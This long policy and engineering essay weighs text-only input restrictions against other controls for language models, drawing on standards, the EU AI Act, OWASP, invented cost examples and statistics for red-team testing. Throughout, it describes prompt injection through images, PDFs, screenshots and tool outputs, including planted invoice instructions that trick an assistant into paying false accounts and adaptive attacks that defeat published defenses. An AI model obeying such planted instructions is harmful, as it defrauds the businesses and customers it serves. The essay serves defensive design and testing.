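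Guardrails and interface blocking give different levels of protection, although the guide offers them as alternatives. The guide defines guardrails to include constraints on a system's outputs and behavior, which may take effect only after the model has processed an image. Blocking images at the interface keeps them from reaching the model, so it counts as a text-only restriction. A separate text interface gives a company that rents its model even more protection, because the supplier then rejects any image the company's own software lets through.

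These are examples, and a company can satisfy the Code in other ways. Sotiropoulos also sets a risk's priority according to how the system is used. He rates prompt injection from outside material as high priority for a recruitment chatbot and low priority for one that summarizes internal documents. A company following the guide could reasonably disable image input in one product and allow it in another.

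### The European standard

The UK clause is now part of a European standard. ETSI, one of the three standards bodies that the European Union recognizes, published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025. It adopted them as EN 304 223 in December, after a vote by national standards organizations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the sentence about superfluous functionalities word for word, including the multimodal example, as Provision 5.1.3-1.2.

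National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. But a company has to follow a European standard only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

A company that follows certain European standards can presume that it meets a particular EU law. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to be one of these standards. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), its entry in Estonia's national catalogue, lists "None" under directives or regulations. The router company could therefore cite the standard as evidence of good practice, but probably could not use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

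Governments can make a voluntary standard binding. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) describes how Australia based mandatory security rules for internet-connected consumer devices on an older ETSI standard. Those rules took effect in March 2026. If a government did the same with EN 304 223, the law would require developers to manage the risk of modalities they don't use, but they could still accept images that serve a purpose.

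ETSI also plans a report that applies the standard to generative AI. The announcement lists deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright as the report's main subjects (ETSI, 2026). Most of these concern what models produce, so the report may add little about image inputs.

### Modality in the EU AI Act and the OWASP list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions modality in three of its annexes without restricting it. Under Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model must record the modality and format of the model's inputs and outputs in technical documentation, which regulators can request. Under Annex XII, it must give similar information to companies that build products on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk as defined in the Act.

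Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission considers when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. The criteria include the model's input and output modalities, number of parameters, amount of training data and number of users. Image input can therefore contribute to a decision that requires the provider to carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act also presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of its input types, so a provider of a very large model could not avoid these duties by removing image input.

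The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify it. A company that relies on the annexes should check their current wording.

OWASP's list of security risks has no legal force, but many security teams work from it. The edition OWASP (2026) published in August draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion, and prompt injection is again at the top. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now also covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, which Invicti calls a mostly undefended route.

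Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident data alone. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the other three quarters. OWASP suggests that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims didn't report them.

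According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defenses, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. OWASP does not recommend text-only input as its main remedy.

### What supporters of a mandate would have to show

As of early December 2026, no government appears to require language models in general to accept only text. Such a mandate would forbid providers to let models in public use read images, audio or video. In 2023, Qi and colleagues warned policymakers and engineers that adding vision to language models widens the attack surface. Their warning gives governments reason to examine multimodal models closely, but it is not a proposal for a ban.

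A general ban on non-text input is hard to justify unless four conditions are all met. Non-text input must add serious risk, developers must be unwilling to remove it voluntarily, the government must be able to enforce the ban, and narrower controls must be inadequate.

### Whether non-text input adds serious risk

Supporters can point to large gaps between modalities in some tests. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports attack success rates of 0% for text and more than 75% for multimodal attacks that require only basic tools. It concludes that developers who test text alone gain false confidence. If image and audio safeguards are this far behind, a government might reasonably doubt that products with those inputs are ready for the public.

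The objection to banning non-text input is that attackers could switch to text. A ban would prevent only the harm they could not cause by typing, and existing experiments do not establish how much that is for skilled attackers. A 0% success rate on one set of typed requests does not mean that a determined attacker would fail with text.

Nobody knows how often attacks through images cause harm in practice. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) found that forged content on a screen changed what agents did in five kinds of task, but notes that these controlled tests do not establish how common such attacks are in deployed systems. It adds that the risk depends on the agent's permissions as well as on how easily a picture misleads it. A ban on images would treat a help desk system that can only answer questions the same as an agent that can transfer money from a bank account.

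The case for requiring text-only input is strongest for harms that an attacker can't reproduce with text. These include the exploitation of flaws in image decoders, the identification of strangers from photographs, and help with laboratory pictures that a beginner couldn't describe. All three justify concern, but none requires banning a customer from sending a photograph of a router, provided the company opens the file safely.

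### Whether developers would act without a law

A developer that removes image input loses customers, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. The victim of a stalker or a biological weapon usually has no contract with the company whose model the attacker used. A company may also hesitate to act first, because users who want to send pictures can move to a rival. A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage.

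If only one company stopped accepting images, users would move to a rival because they value sending pictures. If every company closes image input at once, no company loses customers to another, but all users lose the feature. Competition might therefore keep companies from restricting images even when they should, but whether they should depends on whether the harm prevented is greater than the value lost.

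OpenAI and Apple have restricted images without a law requiring it, but neither removed image input permanently for ordinary users. OpenAI only delayed GPT-4's image input, and Apple's Lockdown Mode is optional.

How much a company will do to prevent attacks without being required to depends on who bears the harm. If a hostile screenshot makes the help desk issue a false refund, the router company loses the money and has a strong reason to prevent it. If the screenshot exposes a customer's address, the customer suffers most of the harm and the company may do too little. A government can correct that without banning images, for example by making companies liable for the customer's loss and letting them choose the cheapest control that works.

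### Whether a government could enforce it

Enforcement would be fairly simple for large hosted services, because there are few of them and a regulator could send pictures to each API and see whether the model answers questions about them. The regulator would also have to write rules for formats such as PDFs and SVG files, and for agents that take their own screenshots, but it could settle most of these cases in guidance.

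Open-weight models are the main obstacle to requiring text-only input. Anyone can already download a multimodal model and run it on a private computer, where regulators cannot see the input. A government could forbid companies to publish new ones, but it could not recall existing copies. People who want to misuse image input would be the most willing to use those copies. A ban on image input could still keep them from using images with the most capable models, if developers offer those models only as hosted services.

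Open weights matter much less for prompt injection and decoder flaws, because the target is usually an honest company. If that company obeys the law and refuses pictures, the attacker's own software doesn't matter. But such a company already has reasons to prevent these attacks, at least when it bears the loss.

A ban is hardest to enforce against deliberate misuse, which companies have the least incentive to prevent, and easiest to enforce against attacks they already want to stop. This weakens the overall argument for a ban. The best remaining target for a law is harm that an honest company's system does to other people, such as leaking its customers' data.

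The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, and the Americans with Disabilities Act requires many businesses to communicate effectively with them. Neither law clearly requires the router company to offer an AI model that reads pictures, since a telephone line with a trained employee might be enough. But a general ban on image input would take away an inexpensive way to meet these duties, and it would do the most harm to blind people who use image descriptions every day.

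A legislature could exempt accessibility services from the ban, but it would then have to decide who may use them. If users only have to declare that they are blind, an attacker can do the same. If they have to provide medical evidence, people with disabilities must hand over private information to use a feature that required no check before the ban. Limiting the exemption to approved apps would avoid some of these problems, but it would give those apps a monopoly over a service that general assistants now provide.

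### Whether narrower controls fall short

None of the narrower controls is reliable enough to use alone. Filters miss many harmful combinations of text and pictures, and detectors for planted instructions still let some through. *MMA-SafetyBench* found that an explicit safety instruction reduced attacks but did not stop them, and recommends combining such instructions with enforcement outside the model. It suggests that systems check any request in a picture against the user's task and the real state of the application, and require confirmation before any consequential action.

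A supporter of a ban could reply that part of this protection is still a research problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an instruction hidden in an image should not gain authority just because software has converted it into text. It recommends labeling extracted text with its source and how far to trust it, but lists security policies that survive such conversion as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a company can't depend on the labels to stop an attack.

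If a law banned image input but allowed images to be converted to text, instructions planted in images would still reach the model. If it also banned conversion, a blind person could not have a letter read into an assistant, and a company could not use a model to process a scanned invoice. Emails and web pages could still carry planted instructions. Limiting an agent's permissions would reduce the damage from all of these, so it is hard to argue that a government should ban images before requiring such limits.

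The premise is more convincing where one mistake could be catastrophic. A government could, for example, require its own officials to block most types of attachment, as Apple's Lockdown Mode does, without requiring the same of everyone who owns a phone.

### Anderljung and Hazell's test

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell argue that governments or companies are justified in restricting what AI systems can do when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm from misuse is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. The last condition matters because a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem they call the misuse–use tradeoff. Their examples are predicting new toxins, creating harmful images and automating phishing, so applying their test to a type of input extends their argument.

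An invented example gives a sense of the tradeoff. Suppose people send 100 million pictures a month to language models in one country, each in a separate conversation, and one in 100,000 is part of a serious misuse. That makes 1,000 misuses. If 80% of those people would succeed by typing or by using another model, a ban prevents 200. In the earlier router example, refusing 60 pictures cost 13 solved problems. At the same rate, the ban would cost

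100,000,000 × 13/60 ≈ 21.7 million

solved problems a month, or about 108,000 for each misuse prevented. If a solved problem is worth €5 on average, the ban is worthwhile only if preventing one of these misuses is worth more than about €540,000.

Most jailbreaks do far less damage than that, while a biological attack could do vastly more. The case for a general ban is therefore strongest when a few extreme cases dominate the calculation, but a narrower restriction also has its greatest advantage in those cases. Suppose a rule that covered only laboratory pictures prevented 50 of the 200 misuses and affected 100,000 legitimate pictures. At the same rate of loss, users would lose about 430 solved problems per misuse prevented, roughly 250 times fewer than under the general ban. The real figures could be very different, and researchers may value their lost answers at much more than €5, but the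 narrower rule would have to be extremely inaccurate to lose this advantage.

A general text-only mandate does poorly on Anderljung and Hazell's test. Some of the possible harm is high, but nobody has shown that other measures are insufficient for most uses, and a ban on every image and recording is hardly targeted at all. A rule for a particular subject, group of officials or type of agent is more likely to pass the test. New evidence could change this assessment, especially evidence of an image attack that takes few resources, works on many hosted models when the best text attacks fail, and gets past other controls.

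### Procurement, disclosure and staged release

Governments have milder instruments than a ban. The table compares three of them with a general mandate.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text-only mandate | All providers in the country | Removes non-text input from compliant services | Large loss for users, and little effect on private copies of open models |
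| Procurement rule | Companies that sell to public bodies | Closes modalities that a public service doesn't use | Doesn't reach products sold only to private customers |
| Disclosure of tests by modality | Developers covered by the rule | Shows buyers where safeguards are weaker | Results depend on the choice of attacks and scoring |
| Staged release | Developers adding a modality | Finds some faults before everyone has access | Delays useful features, and needs an agreed standard for ending the delay |

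A procurement rule could turn the UK clause on superfluous functionalities into a contract term. A tax office buying a chatbot for typed questions could require the supplier to reject images at the programming interface. A public archive buying a model to read old ledgers would allow image input and ask for other controls. The government would bear the drawbacks of its own restrictions, and it could correct a bad rule when the contract ended. Suppliers that built a text-only setting for the tax office might also offer it to the router company.

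Disclosure would help buyers who now see only one overall safety figure. *Beyond Text* calls for systematic evaluations of weaknesses across modalities. A useful disclosure would report how the model handled the same harmful requests as text, images and speech, and what share of harmless requests its safeguards refused. Some of this could go in the documentation of evaluations and adversarial testing that the EU AI Act already requires from providers of models with systemic risk. Regulators can see that documentation, but the router company usually can't, so a disclosure rule would also have to require a public summary.

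Publishing results can help attackers by showing them that a model is weakest on, say, Slovenian lettering. Developers can limit the damage by reporting rates without the attack images and by fixing the worst weaknesses before publishing. Comparisons between companies would also need a common set of requests and scoring method.

Under a staged-release rule, a developer would have to test a new modality with a limited group before releasing it to everyone. The UK Code already contains a mild version of this idea. The text that ETSI adopted recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests. Adding image input to a text product would plausibly count as a major update. A binding rule could give blind users access first, as OpenAI did with Be My Eyes, because they lose the most from a delay.

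Staging would matter most for open models, which a developer can't withdraw once they are released. The developer could release the language model first and its image encoder only after testing. Others might attach their own encoder in the meantime, so the delay would slow misuse but not prevent it.

A government that wants a binding rule now could make the clause on unused functions compulsory, much as Australia did with security requirements for connected devices. To make compliance easy to check, the law could require developers to refuse any modality their product doesn't use, instead of only managing the risk. A regulator could then send a picture to a product sold as text-only and see whether the model receives it. Few users would lose anything, although checking their systems would cost companies some money. A company could still switch on image input later if it found a use for it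 and tested the change.

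## Deciding, enforcing and testing

No law makes this choice for the router company, so it has to decide separately for each of its products. A sensible order is:

1. List every input the task needs, including files, links and whatever the model's tools return.
2. Note who can change the content of each input.
3. Estimate the harm if someone uses an input to mislead the model or to get forbidden help from it.
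4. Compare a text-only restriction with text conversion, input filters, and checks on answers and actions.
5. Choose the control, or combination of controls, with the lowest total cost, counting the harm that remains.
6. Test the whole system as customers will use it.
7. Set a date for the next review, and name the events that would bring it forward.

If the list of inputs shows that nobody needs pictures, the company can refuse them without working out how dangerous they are, because users lose nothing. Deciding who controls an input is harder than it looks, because the company's own records can contain text written by outsiders, such as customers' delivery notes in an order database.

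Sotiropoulos suggests estimating harm by listing every system the AI product connects to, with its permissions on each, and asking a security specialist what damage the product could do with that access. He also advises checking what happens if the model uses these connections in the wrong order. For example, a refund tool may be safe only after an identity check. His guide bases the frequency of such work on risk, from continuously or weekly for high-risk systems to quarterly or annually for low-risk ones.

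### A billing desk, a warehouse agent and a biology assistant

Suppose the router company runs a separate help desk for billing questions on the same multimodal model. Customers ask in writing about double charges and late fees, so the model needs only typed messages and account records. The company should reject all other input at the API. It should also keep its cap on refunds, because typed attacks can still reach the model. It would need to review the restriction if it began accepting photographs of paper bills, or if its supplier changed the model.

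The company's warehouse is a harder case because its old program has no tools for AI models and almost no readable labels, so an agent has to operate it by screenshot. The agent copies orders from the company's web shop into this program, which it couldn't do under a complete text-only restriction. But most of the content that outsiders control is in the web shop, where customers write notes and other firms place advertisements. The company can have a tool deliver each order as text, with only the product, quantity and address. It can then let the agent take screenshots only of the warehouse program, so an adversarial image in an advertisement never reaches the model.

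Customers also type their addresses, so a planted instruction could still get in. The agent's account should be able to enter orders but not change prices or delete stock records. The worst likely result is then a false order, which an employee can cancel. Sotiropoulos accepts cancelling low- or moderate-impact actions afterwards, such as orders for office supplies, but wants a person to approve riskier ones beforehand. If the program's vendor adds tools for AI models, the company should review the decision, because the agent may no longer need screenshots.

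A research institute might offer a biology assistant only to scientists whose identity and work it has checked. These scientists need the assistant to read photographs of gels and cell cultures, many of which are hard to replace with text. Misuse could be catastrophic, but a text-only restriction would mostly deprive honest users of the help they applied for, because a trained virologist intent on misuse could describe a picture in words. The institute would do better to accept pictures, run a classifier on the whole exchange, and have a biosafety officer approve any flagged answer before the user sees it.

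The vetting fails if someone steals a scientist's login. A thief with little training would gain more from picture input than the scientist would, so the institute could ask for a second proof of identity before each session with images. A stolen account or a new model should trigger a review. If the institute opened the assistant to the public, it would no longer know who was asking, so refusing laboratory pictures would make more sense.

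### An invoice assistant in numbers

The router company also has an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and approves small payments. Anyone who can email an invoice controls both the content and the format of an input. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company receives about 12,000 harmless invoices a year, of which 2,400 are scans without a text layer. It also receives 40 hostile scans and 20 hostile invoices with a text layer, each containing an instruction to pay a false account. The assistant follows the planted instruction in 30% of the hostile scans but only 5% of those with a text layer, because its detector for such instructions works better on text. That makes 12 + 1 = 13 false payments a year. Each costs €1,500, the most the assistant can approve alone.

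Under a text-only restriction, employees enter the scans by hand at €5 each. Half of the hostile scans come back with a text layer, and the assistant follows the instructions in 5% of these 20, so the restriction leaves two false payments. Conversion passes only a date, an amount and an account number to the main model. This stops planted instructions but not every false account number, and employees must handle the 10% of scans with notes or stamps. An input filter stops half of the hostile scans that would otherwise succeed, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, which cost €5 each to check. With a payment check, ordinary software holds any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier's record until an employee phones the supplier, at €10 per call.

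| Option (invented figures, per year) | Attacks prevented, of 13 | Invoices handled by hand | Harmless invoices wrongly held | Running cost | Total cost, including remaining fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 0 | 0 | 0 | €0 | €19,500 |
| Text-only restriction | 11 | 2,400 | 0 | €500 | €15,500 |
| Conversion to fixed fields | 8 | 240 | 0 | €2,500 | €11,200 |
| Input filter on scans | 6 | 0 | 120 | €2,000 | €13,100 |
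| Payment check | 10 | 0 | 300 | €1,000 | €8,500 |

The restriction prevents the most fraud, but the payment check is cheapest because employees don't have to deal with the scans. Adding any of the other controls to the payment check would cost more than it saved, assuming the check stops the same share of the attacks that get past the other control.

The choice changes if suppliers stop sending scans. With S harmless scans a year, the restriction costs

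€3,000 + €500 + €5 × S,

where the €3,000 is the remaining fraud. This equals the €8,500 cost of the payment check when S = 1,000. Below 1,000 scans a year, the restriction is the cheapest option in the table. The company could therefore adopt the payment check now and plan a review for when the number of scans approaches 1,000. If every hostile scan came back as text, instead of half of them, the threshold would fall to 700.

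The result depends even more on how well text attacks work. If the assistant also obeyed 30% of the hostile text invoices, the restriction would leave 12 false payments and cost €18,500 a year even with no scans to enter by hand, compared with about €10,200 for the payment check. A company that has tested only image attacks doesn't know how often its assistant would obey hostile text.

Some experimental evidence supports using ordinary software for checks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive setups against an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When software checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret is easier than judging most answers, but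 comparing an account number with a supplier's record is similarly simple.

### Enforcing a text-only restriction

A company that accepts only text should list the formats it accepts and refuse the rest, because a list of forbidden formats lets through any format it omits. The check has to run on the company's server, since a user can bypass anything that runs only in the browser. It should run before any software opens the file. The company also needs a second check just before each call to the model, because input from every route passes through that point.

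Anthropic's *PDF support* lists three ways to give Claude a PDF: in the request itself, as a web address, or as the identifier of a file uploaded earlier. A filter that searches requests for encoded files would miss the last two. Similarly, a typed link is only text until a program fetches the page behind it. That program should check what it has received, since an address ending in ".txt" can lead to a picture.

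Tool output needs the same check. Many companies connect models to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Its specification page *Tools* (2026) allows a tool to return text, images, sound, links or embedded files. The protocol requires whoever runs the tool to sanitize its output, but that may be an outside firm, so the company should inspect each result itself. A tool can also declare a fixed structure for its results, and the protocol recommends that the receiving software check results against that structure. For the warehouse agent, the company could reject any order that contains more than a product, a quantity and an address. Screenshots need a separate rule, which for this agent would allow them only from the warehouse program.

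A company that runs an open model can disable image input in the software that serves it. In vLLM, a program for running such models, one setting reduces the number of images, recordings and videos allowed per prompt to zero. The default limit is 999 of each, unless the model has a lower one. A limit of zero doesn't block vectors computed elsewhere, which an operator can let users send in place of a picture. Vectors give an attacker even more freedom than pictures do, because the attacker can choose values that no picture would produce. vLLM leaves this feature off by default and warns operators to enable it only for trusted users. Another setting refuses vectors for a particular type of input even when the feature is on.

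When the company refuses a file, it should tell the user so and explain what to do instead. If it silently converts the file, the user doesn't know that the model never saw, for example, a stamp on an invoice. The company also doesn't see how many people wanted to send pictures, a number it needs at its next review. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a hiring chatbot that stops accepting Word documents for security reasons, and recommends explaining such changes to its users.

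### Failures and their signs

PDFs are the most likely way for images to get past a text-only restriction. Anthropic turns every page of a PDF into an image and gives Claude both the image and the extracted text. One of Amazon Bedrock's APIs extracts only the text unless the customer turns on citations. A developer who wants the assistant to cite its sources could therefore enable image input by accident.

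The change would show up in the amount of input the supplier bills for. According to Anthropic, a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text and about 7,000 with page images. Dense text also uses many tokens, so a fixed alarm level would produce false alarms. Sending the same test document every day and watching for a jump in token use is better. The document could contain a picture of a red triangle that its text doesn't mention. If the model can answer a question about the triangle, some form of the picture has reached it. A colored shape is better than a printed word, because character recognition could pass the word on as permitted text.

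A model update can add a modality that the old rules don't mention. If the company's software blocks only images and the new model also accepts sound, recordings will get through. Signs of this include new input types in the supplier's documentation and the service accepting test recordings it used to reject. Sotiropoulos suggests that suppliers offer customers a trial of each new version. The company should stay on its current version until the new one passes its tests, and record every change to its settings so it can trace a failure.

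A tool can start returning pictures without any change to the model. For example, a parcel-tracking tool that used to return only "delivered" might add a photograph of the doorstep. The Model Context Protocol can notify the company's software when the list of available tools changes, but the list may stay the same when an existing tool changes what it returns. The type label on each result is a better sign, so the software should raise an alarm whenever that label isn't "text".

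Employees may move to services the company hasn't approved, and this is the hardest failure to detect. Someone with 20 scans to type in may photograph them and send them to a chatbot on a personal phone, where none of the company's filters, permissions or logs apply. The office network's records may show visits to other AI services, but not if people use their own connections. Another sign is a fall in refused uploads with no rise in manual work. Punishing employees would probably make the practice harder to detect. The company could instead offer an approved way to handle pictures, such as an isolated converter or a colleague with time to enter the scans.

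### What a test can prove

The company has to test whether anything except text reaches the model and how often attacks succeed. If ordinary software enforces the restriction, it should treat the same file the same way every time, so one attempt for each format and route is usually enough until something changes. A model's answers vary, so the company needs many attempts to estimate an attack's success rate.

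If no attack succeeds in n attempts, the true rate p could still be above zero. Eypasch (1995) explains how to find an upper limit in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons who report operations without complications. The chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean attempts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1%. A true rate of 1% would produce a clean test about one time in 20, and a higher rate would do so less often. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean attempts. In the surgical reports Eypasch examined, nobody had suffered a particular severe injury, yet the results were compatible with true rates from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

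A rate of 1% per attempt may be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers made 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals without a special attack prompt, and a manual check found at least one success for roughly 42% of the goals. The company should decide how many attempts its other controls allow an attacker, and report the chance of at least one success in that many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reduces the testing required by predicting success over as many as 1,000 attempts from a much smaller sample.

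The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten attack designs, each tried in 30 slightly different wordings, and that a design either always works or never does. The company then has only ten independent observations, so the upper limit is 26%, not 1%, and testing more rewordings of the same designs would not lower it.

Even with 300 truly different attacks, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't. The remaining gap can be large, as it was for a defense called MetaSecAlign. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a public set of prompt injections, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports 96% in the same setting for adaptive attacks, which were found by searching for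 ones that worked against that defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports at most 50% for a group of defenses that includes MetaSecAlign. The success rate of adaptive attacks evidently depends on the attacker's method, so the company shouldn't treat a measured rate as a maximum either.

When no attack succeeds in a test, it may also mean that the attack software failed. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist planted instructions, reports tests with an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defense, the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness. The company can check for this problem by running the same attacks on a copy of its system without the defense. If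 they all fail there too, the test has shown very little about the defense.

A test of a text-only restriction must include text attacks, or it will miss attackers who switch from images to text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company picks 300 actions an attacker might want and tries to cause each one once with text and once with an image. Text succeeds for 15 and images for 18, with six in both groups, for a total of 27 actions. The company then turns off image input and replaces each image attempt with a second, different text attempt, which succeeds for seven more actions. The restriction has reduced the attacker's successes from 27 to 22, whereas a test with images alone would have shown a fall from 18 to zero.

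The company has to score the tests the same way before and after the restriction. For planted instructions, it can check its payment records instead of asking another model to judge the answers. Jailbreaks are harder to score because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, some procedures give high marks to incoherent answers only because they contain no refusal, so people should read a sample of the supposed successes. The test also needs harmless requests, including invoices with stamps and photographs of setup guides, to measure how often the controls hinder customers. Sotiropoulos recommends independent testers and, for a chatbot that accepts PDFs, tests with instructions planted in uploaded files.

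The company can use the results in its comparison of costs, but it shouldn't treat the upper limits as estimates. Suppose no attack succeeds in 300 attempts against the input filter or in 3,000 against the payment check. Their upper limits are 1% and 0.1%, so the filter looks ten times worse only because the company tested it less. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later. They recommend starting from what is already known, such as results for similar systems, and updating it with the test. Formulas that assume no prior knowledge can disagree. After 300 failed attacks, two common ones give estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%. With so few attempts, the company would have to try both estimates in its comparison and see whether its decision changes.
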